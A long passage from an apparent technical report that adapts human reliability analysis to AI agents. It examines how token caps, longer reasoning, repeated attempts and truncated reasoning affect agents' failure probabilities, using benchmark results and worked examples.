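Converting human minutes to tokens at a fixed rate would not solve this. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each bug only weakly predicted how many tokens the agents used, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the same order. Of the bugs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of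 the bugs rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average bug rated at under 15 minutes.

The analyst could measure the agent directly in seconds, tokens, steps or money. Seconds are the natural unit when a physical process sets the deadline. But they depend on the company that runs the model and on the agent's setup, so METR does not report them. An analyst would have to time the exact installation the plant would use.

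Tokens avoid that problem, but it is unclear which ones to count. In the agents that Bai and colleagues studied, the model receives the whole history of the run again at each step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 new tokens. After 20 steps, the run contains 40,000 new tokens, but the total is 420,000 counting the history received again at each step. Doubling the run to 40 steps doubles the new tokens to 80,000 but nearly quadruples the total, to 1.64 million.

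The ratio is different again when measured in money, because companies charge less for text that the model has already processed. If re-reading costs a tenth as much per token as new text, the 40-step run costs three times as much as the 20-step run. An agent that needs 20 steps and has enough for 40 therefore has twice what it needs in steps, 3.0 times in money and 3.9 times in total tokens. The choice of unit could decide the rating on a scale that changes level at a ratio of two.

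Prices and token counts can even move in opposite directions. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in the results of an agent's tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. The article also cites a comparison in which the cost of completing the same feature with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

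Steps are easy to count, but they can range from a single short command to several pages of reasoning. The most practical choice is to use the same unit as the limit and record the others in case the limit changes. For a token cap, the analyst must also know whether re-reading counts towards it.

### Runs that stop early, run long or never succeed

Whichever unit the analyst picks, the time required depends largely on the model, because a run ends when the model submits its work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 bugs that all eight models could solve. An estimate of the time required therefore applies only to one model in one harness on one task, and an update to the model or the harness could change it.

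Asking the agent to estimate its token use does not help much. When Bai and colleagues had models inspect a bug and predict how many tokens they would need, the predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low. An analyst who relied on them would overstate the margin.

A median over all of an agent's past runs can overstate how long a successful run takes, because failed runs are often longer than successful ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places. Failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones and took longer. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gave agents a series of changes to make to one program. Failed attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many output tokens as successful ones in the same round.

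*EvoCode-Bench* warns that hard problems may cause both the failure and the extra work. Even so, a median over all runs can greatly overestimate what success requires. The estimate should use only successful runs, just as a crew's response time in the simulator is the time to a correct response.

Agents fail some tasks on every run. METR reports that on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a task is beyond the model's ability, the time required is infinite, so no budget is adequate. The agent may still use much of its budget. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of the eight models could fix than on the bugs that all of them fixed. They suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

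An agent can fail a task repeatedly and still be capable of it. METR runs each task six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all six about half the time. An analyst may therefore be unable to tell whether no finite budget would be enough for the task or the agent is just unreliable at it.

### A token cap, step by step

Because of these difficulties, an analyst can estimate only the distribution of tokens over an agent's successful runs. Suppose a hypothetical agent's successful runs take a median of 40,000 tokens without a cap and follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.8. This count includes each token once, when it first appears. An operator then caps every run at 80,000 tokens.

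The share of successful runs that would need more than 80,000 tokens is

1 − Φ( ln(80,000 / 40,000) / 0.8 ) = 1 − Φ(0.87) = 19%.

The cap therefore cuts off about one in five runs that would have succeeded. SPAR-H's ratio is exactly 2, the top of the range for extra time. If SPAR-H's 30-minute condition had an equivalent in tokens, the multiplier for that range would divide the error probability by ten.

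The result depends strongly on σ. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same bug cost about twice as much as the cheapest, on average. If costs were lognormal, σ would be about 0.3 and the cap would cut off only 1% of successful runs. A σ of 0.8 is more plausible for a mixture of similar tasks than for repeated runs of one task. The twofold difference is an average, though, and some pairs of runs on the same bug differed by a factor of up to 30.

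The cap also distorts any data collected under it. The longest 19% of would-be successes appear as failures, and the median of the remaining successes is about 33,000 tokens. The analyst would conclude that the cap was 2.4 times the time required and rate it as expansive. To avoid this, the analyst has to measure the time required in runs with a much higher cap. METR checks whether its models had enough tokens for a similar reason.

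The calculation assumes that the agent works the same way with and without the cap. An agent warned about its limit may work differently, and experiments that cut reasoning short can test that directly.

### What nominal time would have to mean

In SPAR-H, the baseline applies unchanged when the available time is nominal. For an AI agent, the baseline would be a failure rate from tests, so the nominal budget would have to be the one used in those tests. It would also have to be large enough that the cap rarely ended a run that would otherwise have succeeded. If "rarely" means 1% of such runs, the nominal budget for the hypothetical agent is 257,000 tokens, more than six times the median.

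The analyst could then define a multiplier for any other cap by dividing the failure probability at that cap by the failure probability at the nominal cap. The table gives these multipliers for two agents with the same distribution of tokens. Without a cap, agent A would succeed on 70% of runs and agent B on 99%.

| Cap in tokens | Would-be successes lost | Agent A fails | A's multiplier | Agent B fails | B's multiplier |
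|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 50% | 65% | 2.1 | 51% | 25 |
| 80,000 | 19% | 44% | 1.4 | 20% | 10 |
| 160,000 | 4% | 33% | 1.07 | 5% | 2.6 |
| 257,000 (nominal) | 1% | 31% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost none | 30% | 0.98 | 1% | 0.5 |

No single list of multipliers would work for both agents, because the same 80,000-token cap multiplies Agent A's failure probability by 1.4 and the other agent's by 10. Agent A's multiplier cannot exceed 3.3, because it fails 31% of the time at the nominal budget and a probability cannot exceed 1.

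The NRC's formula with P_c and P_t avoids this problem. For agent A, P_c is 0.30, the chance of failure with ample tokens, and P_t is 0.19, the share of would-be successes that the cap cuts off. The total failure probability is then 1 − 0.70 × 0.81, or about 43%, which matches the table apart from rounding. To assess a different cap, an analyst changes only P_t.

The bottom row of the table also differs from SPAR-H's treatment of extra and expansive time. Nearly four times the nominal budget reduces agent A's failure probability by only about 2%, because it usually fails by submitting wrong work with tokens left. To fail less often, it would have to use the larger budget to reason for longer before submitting or to make more than one attempt.

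## How accuracy grows with more reasoning and more attempts

Researchers have measured what models gain from longer reasoning in one run and from repeated attempts, and the two gains follow different curves.

### Longer reasoning in one run

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, against the computation spent on each problem. The points rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic computation axis, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a reasoning benchmark, explained that this means accuracy rises linearly while computation rises exponentially. If ten times the computation added 20 percentage points, a hundred times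 would add 40. The gains must eventually shrink, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Newer models have effort settings that let a user choose roughly how much the model reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, total output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%.

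Artificial Analysis also lists the time per task for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's scores come from a different version of the firm's index, so they are not comparable with Fable's.

| Effort setting | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium reasoning roughly doubles the time and adds nine points of accuracy, while going from medium to maximum nearly triples the time and adds only five. The curve therefore flattens even on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy can also fall with more reasoning. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the accuracy of two smaller models on AIME problems peaked at 12,000 tokens.

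Extra reasoning corrects some kinds of failure better than others. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to raise the effort if the model skipped a file, did not run the tests or gave up partway through a change. If the model had all the information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, it recommends a more capable model instead. All of these failures count towards P_c, the chance of going wrong even with enough time. A higher effort setting lowers part of P_c, whereas spare time for a control-room crew mainly lowers P_t, the chance of being late.

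### Agents with larger token limits

A token limit resembles the time available in HRA more closely than an effort setting does, because it ends the run whether or not the agent has finished. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the security company Irregular raised such limits in tests of hacking skill. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the limit, up to 50 million tokens, added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As the limit grew, the average cost per success fell at first, then rose because a growing share of the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone irreparably wrong.

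Longer attacks showed a similar pattern. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

Raising the token limit helps partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 289 software and cyber tasks, and this minimum rises with the time the task takes a human. A tight limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to 14 hours. Bai and colleagues found only a weak link between human time and tokens, but they studied software bugs over a narrower range of difficulty, so the two results may both be right.

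AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular horizon estimates, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Many of the failures behind those estimates therefore fall under P_t, so the estimates would overstate the failure probability of an agent with ample tokens.

Gains in accuracy vary widely between kinds of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit to the one used in the study. Because the size of that increase varies greatly, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

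| Benchmark | Limit raised from | To | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
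| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to improve very little in the gain column only because its limit rose by little more than a third. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

In most runs the models did not use up the larger limits. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, and an analyst would need the score based on the last submission.

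The benefit of a larger budget also varies across security tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success rose with the budget on an offensive benchmark but did not improve meaningfully on a defensive one.

Raising the token limit tenfold also allows less than ten times the work, because history the model re-reads counts toward the limit in these tests. Early in a run, ten times the tokens allow only about three times the steps. McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace old history with a summary once it passed 130,000 tokens, and from then on the number of steps grows more nearly in proportion to the tokens used.

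### Repeated attempts at one task

If attempts at a task succeed independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each further attempt multiplies the probability that all fail by 1 − p, and doubling the number of attempts squares that probability. If four attempts leave a 10% chance of failure, eight leave 1% and 16 leave 0.01%.

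In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts help in practice, using up to 10,000 per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, the chance that all 250 would fail would be less than one in a million billion, yet 44% of the bugs remained unsolved.

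Brown and colleagues describe such results with the curve

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%.

### Why the average improves slowly

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap by the spread across tasks of p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt. The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k across tasks. Tasks with a high p are usually solved within a few attempts, and those still unsolved after k attempts mostly have a p below about 1/k. How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many tasks have a very small p.

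If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), with b now positive, the share of tasks with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). For large k, the average failure rate then follows a power law, falling as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this form of density near p = 0. When they tested 128 mathematics problems, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but followed a power law on average.

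The table gives failure rates for four hypothetical sets of tasks, assuming a perfect checker. In the second set, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1). The third uses a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.3, which puts most tasks near 0 or 1. In the fourth, half the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half are impossible.

| Attempts | All tasks p = 0.5 | Even spread | Most near 0 or 1 | Half 0.5, half impossible |
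|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 6% | 50% |

For the last set, pass@k = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^k). This is 25% for one attempt, 37.5% for two and 48.4% for five, and it levels off at 50%. Applying the single-task formula to the average p of 0.25 would give 94% after ten attempts.

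Each failure in this set is also evidence that the task is impossible. The first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 25% chance of success. After five failures, the chance that the task is solvable is only 3%, so the sixth attempt has a 1.5% chance of success. HCR's knowledge-based curve similarly has a falling hazard rate.

A run of 250 failures cannot show that p is zero, only that it is probably below about 1.2%. The unsolved SWE-bench bugs may therefore include both impossible tasks and ones that are very rarely solved. Impossible tasks would produce a plateau and rarely solved ones a slow power law, but the two may look the same in data up to 250 attempts.

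### Choosing among the attempts

A high pass@k helps only if the operator can pick out the correct answer. Brown and colleagues could check software and formal proofs automatically, but not ordinary mathematics problems. For those, they tried majority voting (taking the most common answer), scoring the answers with a second model, and combining the two. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the most improved of the three methods went only from 40.5% to 41.4% accuracy. If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, more attempts make majority voting more likely to choose the wrong answer.

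Better selection among attempts can recover more of the gain from making many of them. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt, 83% by majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model chose among 1,000. In a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem, a related model scored 213 points when OpenAI's software selected the submissions and 156 when they were chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, because the contest's judge checked them all.

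Even a fairly accurate checker limits the accuracy an agent can reach by making more attempts. If 10% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones. An agent that submits the first accepted answer will be right at most 69% of the time, however many attempts it makes. On a harder task, where 1% of attempts are right, the limit is 17%. Real software tests accept some wrong answers and also reject some right ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

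A checker can help more if the agent sees the check results while working. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a Claude model attempted 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% and a loop of writing, testing and revising solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. With 20,000, the loop solved at least 97.8%. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam gained a model 9 points, or 25 if it was told whether each answer was right. In a control room, such feedback would have to meet much the same conditions as the NRC sets for crediting recovery.

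### One long run or several short ones

The same total token budget can be used for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full limit with ten runs at a tenth of it, counting the ten as successful if any one succeeded. Splitting the budget raised success from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting helped only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens, because shorter runs ended before the agent had made much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

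Some tasks, such as speeding up a program, have better and worse results but no pass mark. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares results on 14 such problems using Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one side makes n independent attempts and the other makes m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side wins are n to m. Ten times as many independent attempts therefore always raise the rating by 400 points.

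In several cases, the four agents that Liu and colleagues tested gained more than this at first, but all four had gained less overall by the largest budgets, near 100 million tokens. On one puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions scored 264 points higher than using a single session and 355 points higher than using ten. The steady 400-point gain does not mean that the probability of failure falls steadily, because Elo ratings depend only on which result is better, not by how much.

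### What a tenfold budget buys

The last column of the table below gives the average multiplier on the failure probability for each doubling of the budget. The crew's response times follow the lognormal curve with σ = 0.77, the widest average spread in the simulator experiments, and its time budget starts at the median response time. The cyber example is AISI's illustration of a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30%.

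| Case | Budget multiplied by | Failure before | Failure after | Multiplier per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew has not responded | 10 | 50% | 0.14% | 0.17 |
| One task, p = 0.5, perfect checker | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B on mathematics, perfect checker | 100 | 17% | 1.6% | 0.70 |
| The same, best selection method | 100 | 59.5% | 58.6% | 0.998 |
| SWE-bench Lite, separate attempts | 250 | 84% | 44% | 0.92 |
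| Cyber tasks, longer runs | 25 | 95% | 70% | 0.94 |

With repeated attempts, the success rate on one solvable task improves about as fast as the crew's curve. Results for whole benchmarks improve far more slowly, largely because they average over tasks. A crew's curve describes different crews facing the same event, while a benchmark curve describes one model facing different tasks. So even when a benchmark curve is flat, extra attempts at a particular task might remove nearly all the failures or none.

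The curves also level off for different reasons. THERP's nominal curve flattens at one failure in 100,000 after a day, and misdiagnosis keeps a crew's total failure probability above that level. An agent's curve flattens when the remaining tasks are too hard for the model, when the checker can't identify the right answers, or when the model stops producing new answers. This can happen while the failure rate is still 30% or 50%.

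No fixed multiplier on the failure rate per doubling fits all these data. For a single solvable task, the multiplier shrinks with every doubling of attempts, because each doubling squares the failure probability. For a set that includes impossible tasks, it rises towards 1. The mathematics results come closest to a power law, which would give a constant multiplier, at 0.70 between 100 and 10,000 attempts. But that figure holds only with a perfect checker, and the end of the curve depends on two unsolved problems out of 128.

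For agents on AISI's cyber tasks, a fixed gain in percentage points per doubling of the token budget fits better than a fixed multiplier on the failure rate, up to the tested limit of 50 million tokens. In the example, each doubling adds 5.4 points to the success rate. The first doubling lowers the failure rate from 95% to 89.6%, a multiplier of 0.94, but the same gain would halve a failure rate of 10.8%. The line would reach zero failures after 13 more doublings beyond 50 million tokens, so it must bend somewhere outside the measured range. None of these benchmark results support SPAR-H's multiplier of 0.1 for up to twice the nominal time.

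## What happens when reasoning is cut short

SPAR-H sets the failure probability to 1 when time is inadequate, because a crew that cannot finish has failed. A language model that runs out of tokens may still answer correctly. Truncation (stopping a model before it would have stopped by itself) can have three outcomes. The model may not have an answer yet, it may give a premature answer, which is a guess from unfinished reasoning, or it may already have reached the correct answer, so that it loses only further checking. How often each outcome occurs depends partly on how the operator enforces the limit.

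### Ways to enforce a budget

The simplest way to cut reasoning short is a hard cap, where the software stops the model's output at a set number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. Reasoning models usually write their answer last, so a run that hits the cap often contains no answer.

The software can avoid this by ending the reasoning at the limit and forcing the model to answer from what it has written so far. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) forced answers in two ways. For some models, they inserted the marker that closes the reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and allowed only a few more tokens. For others, they sent the unfinished reasoning back in a new request, with reasoning switched off, and asked for a best answer.

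The operator can also state the budget in the prompt and leave the model to keep to it.

An early-exit rule stops the model once further reasoning looks unlikely to change the answer. Wang, Xue and colleagues had a cheaper model, Jev, read the reasoning every 500 tokens and choose an answer. One rule ended the run when Jev chose the same answer twice in a row with enough confidence. In a replay of recorded runs, the rule saved 69% of the cost and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. A fixed cap chosen separately for each model and test, with Jev again giving the answer, saved 63% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. A well-chosen fixed cap was therefore enough to get most of the saving.

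### Budget forcing in s1

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced budget forcing, a method for shortening or lengthening a model's reasoning. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning to produce s1-32B. To enforce a maximum length, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". To enforce a minimum, they suppressed that marker when the model tried to stop and added "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work.

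| Test | No forcing | Maximum of about 30,000 tokens | Best result with budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 contest problems) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 contest problems) | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 56.6% | 57.6% | 59.6% |

The cap on reasoning raised two of the scores by only two questions each, because it made the model give a best guess when it was stuck in a loop. Longer reasoning also improved the AIME score by only two problems, and accuracy levelled off once the researchers had made the model continue six times.

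Stating the budget in the prompt worked much worse. The model kept to the stated token limit in only two of five test runs on AIME, and its best accuracy was 40%. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the model could not count tokens reliably, even after being trained to. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. A stated budget therefore cannot serve as a deadline unless something else enforces it.

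### How scoring changes the curve

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split accuracy under a limit of b tokens into two parts:

accuracy(b) = F(b) × A_finished + (1 − F(b)) × A_cut.

F(b) is the share of runs that finish within the limit. A_finished is the accuracy of those runs, and A_cut is the accuracy of the rest.

In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B had 512 tokens to solve each of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. It finished 37.4% of them and got 99.0% of those right. For the others, the grading software searched the unfinished text for an answer and took the last number if it found nothing better. This gave the right answer 31.8% of the time. Overall accuracy was 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318, or 56.9%. If every unfinished run had counted as a failure, accuracy would have been 37.0%.

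Setting A_cut to zero turns the formula into the NRC's, with F(b) as 1 − P_t and A_finished as 1 − P_c. HRA therefore assumes that a late crew never succeeds. The 99.0% is a poor estimate of 1 − P_c for the whole test because the problems the model finished within 512 tokens were probably the easier ones.

The next table compares the two scoring rules and adds accuracy without reasoning. The last row averages the results of seven models on five multiple-choice tests from the study by Wang, Xue and colleagues.

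| Model and limit | Runs finished | Accuracy if unfinished runs fail | Accuracy if cut runs can still score | Accuracy without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 256 tokens | 1.4% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 512 tokens | 37.4% | 37.0% | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| Seven models, 1,500 tokens | 55% | at most 55% | 71.7% | 53.4% |

With a 256-token limit, the choice of scoring rule changes Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy by a factor of 13. The model did best under both limits when it answered directly, which took about 150 tokens. Larger models can lose more accuracy under the same limit because they reason for longer. With a 512-token limit, the study's 27-billion-parameter model finished 0.7% of its runs and scored 18.4% when it reasoned first, compared with 95.5% when it answered directly.

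The seven models reached 76.9% without a limit, so forcing answers at 1,500 tokens lowered their score by about five points. The multiple-choice format helps models that are cut short, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A control-room crew that has not finished its diagnosis has no short list of answers to guess from.

Accuracy also depends on what produces the final answer. When Jev read the last 1,000 or so tokens of each unfinished run and chose the answer, accuracy at the 1,500-token limit was 75.8% instead of 71.7%. The same truncated reasoning can therefore give a failure probability of 24% or 28%.

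A run that is cut short may also already contain the right answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9% when the researchers lowered its cap from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. Since 93.3% of runs hit the lower cap, finished runs could account for at most about seven points of the accuracy, if both averages weight the tests equally. The rest must have come from answers in unfinished text. Versions of the model trained to reason briefly scored 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same length. In HRA terms, this training reduced the time required instead of reducing the time available, as the cap did.

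The right scoring rule for a risk analysis depends on what the plant would do with an unfinished run. Suppose people take over whenever the agent gives no answer, and they fail 10% of the time. With Qwen3-8B's figures at 512 tokens, the total failure probability is about 7%, made up of 0.4% from wrong finished answers and 6.3% from failed takeovers. If the software instead extracts an answer from every unfinished run and the plant acts on it, the failure probability is 43%. Extracting answers raises the model's accuracy, but it turns some visible failures into wrong answers that people may not notice.

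### Whether unfinished reasoning misleads the model

A model might do worse with an unfinished chain of reasoning than with no reasoning at all. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used on mathematics problems. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems with ordinary reasoning and 53% when told to answer without any. At 10%, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17% with reasoning and 67% without. Grok 4.1 still solved 83% with reasoning at 10% of its usual tokens, so the effect varies greatly between models.

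*Broken Chains* attributes the models' low scores to incomplete reasoning, which it says actively misleads them. But a token limit can also cut off the answer itself, and the paper does not count runs without an answer separately from wrong ones. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect missing answers.

Forcing models to answer separates the two effects better. In tests by Wang, Xue and colleagues, models that had to answer after 500 tokens of reasoning scored 65.5% on average, compared with 53.4% after none. Partial reasoning helped overall but was sometimes misleading. When Jev read reasoning cut at a tenth of its full length, 6.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong.

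### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, set off a dispute about whether failures on long puzzles came from poor reasoning or from limits on output. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

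The models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. Around the same point they also started to reason less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason has a limit that a larger budget does not remove.

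Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the researchers had confused reasoning with writing out the answer. The solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet the researchers had scored those cases as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a program to print the moves for 15 disks. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

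These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models choose to shorten long answers. The evidence includes a model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs in a revision of their paper. They also reported that the first wrong move in Tower of Hanoi came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Neither the token limit nor a decision to abbreviate explains errors this early well. They were made with enough tokens available, so they count towards P_c.

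Later tests mostly support this division. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single output was long. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports another Tower of Hanoi test, in which no run reached the 30,000-token limit, so a shortage of tokens was not the main cause of failure there either.

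The eight-disk threshold applies to models from 2025, and newer ones may get further. Whether Lawsen's programs count as solving the 15-disk puzzle depends on the task. Writing a correct program is enough if the agent can run it, but not if the agent must make every move itself. An analyst has to settle which case applies before using either result.

### Whether models change strategy when time is short

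People who know that time is short may skip checks or settle for the most likely diagnosis. A model can adapt this way only if it has information about its limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches when allowed up to 30, and 14.2 when allowed up to 100. With a limit of 10, it averaged 7.9 searches and answered 10.3% of the questions correctly.

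The researchers then showed the agent how many searches it had used and how many remained. With the limit of ten, accuracy rose to 12.8%, about the same as the 12.6% it had reached with a limit of 100 and no display. But the display came with advice on how to search at different budget levels, so some of the gain may have come from the advice.

The token-cap example assumed that an agent works the same way with and without a cap. Given these results, that assumption looks reasonable for an agent that cannot see its budget, but the analyst would need new measurements at each cap for an agent that can.

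Even when models know their budget, they often allocate it badly. In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems to solve with one shared budget, set at 20% or 80% of what each model would normally use. Only one of the six main models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, changed its strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget more than half the time. With the smaller budget, models most often missed problems within their ability because they had used too much of it on the others. With the larger one, they more often stopped after partial progress.

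In the tests without tools at the 80% budget, three of the six models solved fewer problems than an equal division of the budget would have allowed. The comparison favours equal division, though, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt solved it within a sixth of the budget.

Agents are also slow to recognise that they will fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each turn how much more budget they needed, or whether the task had become impossible. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time once 60% of the budget had been used. They usually predicted failure only in the last 20%. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

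Such late warnings would limit how much a human fallback could help. If an agent had 20 minutes for a diagnosis and warned the crew in the last 20% of that time, the crew would have at most four minutes to take over.

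## Tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse

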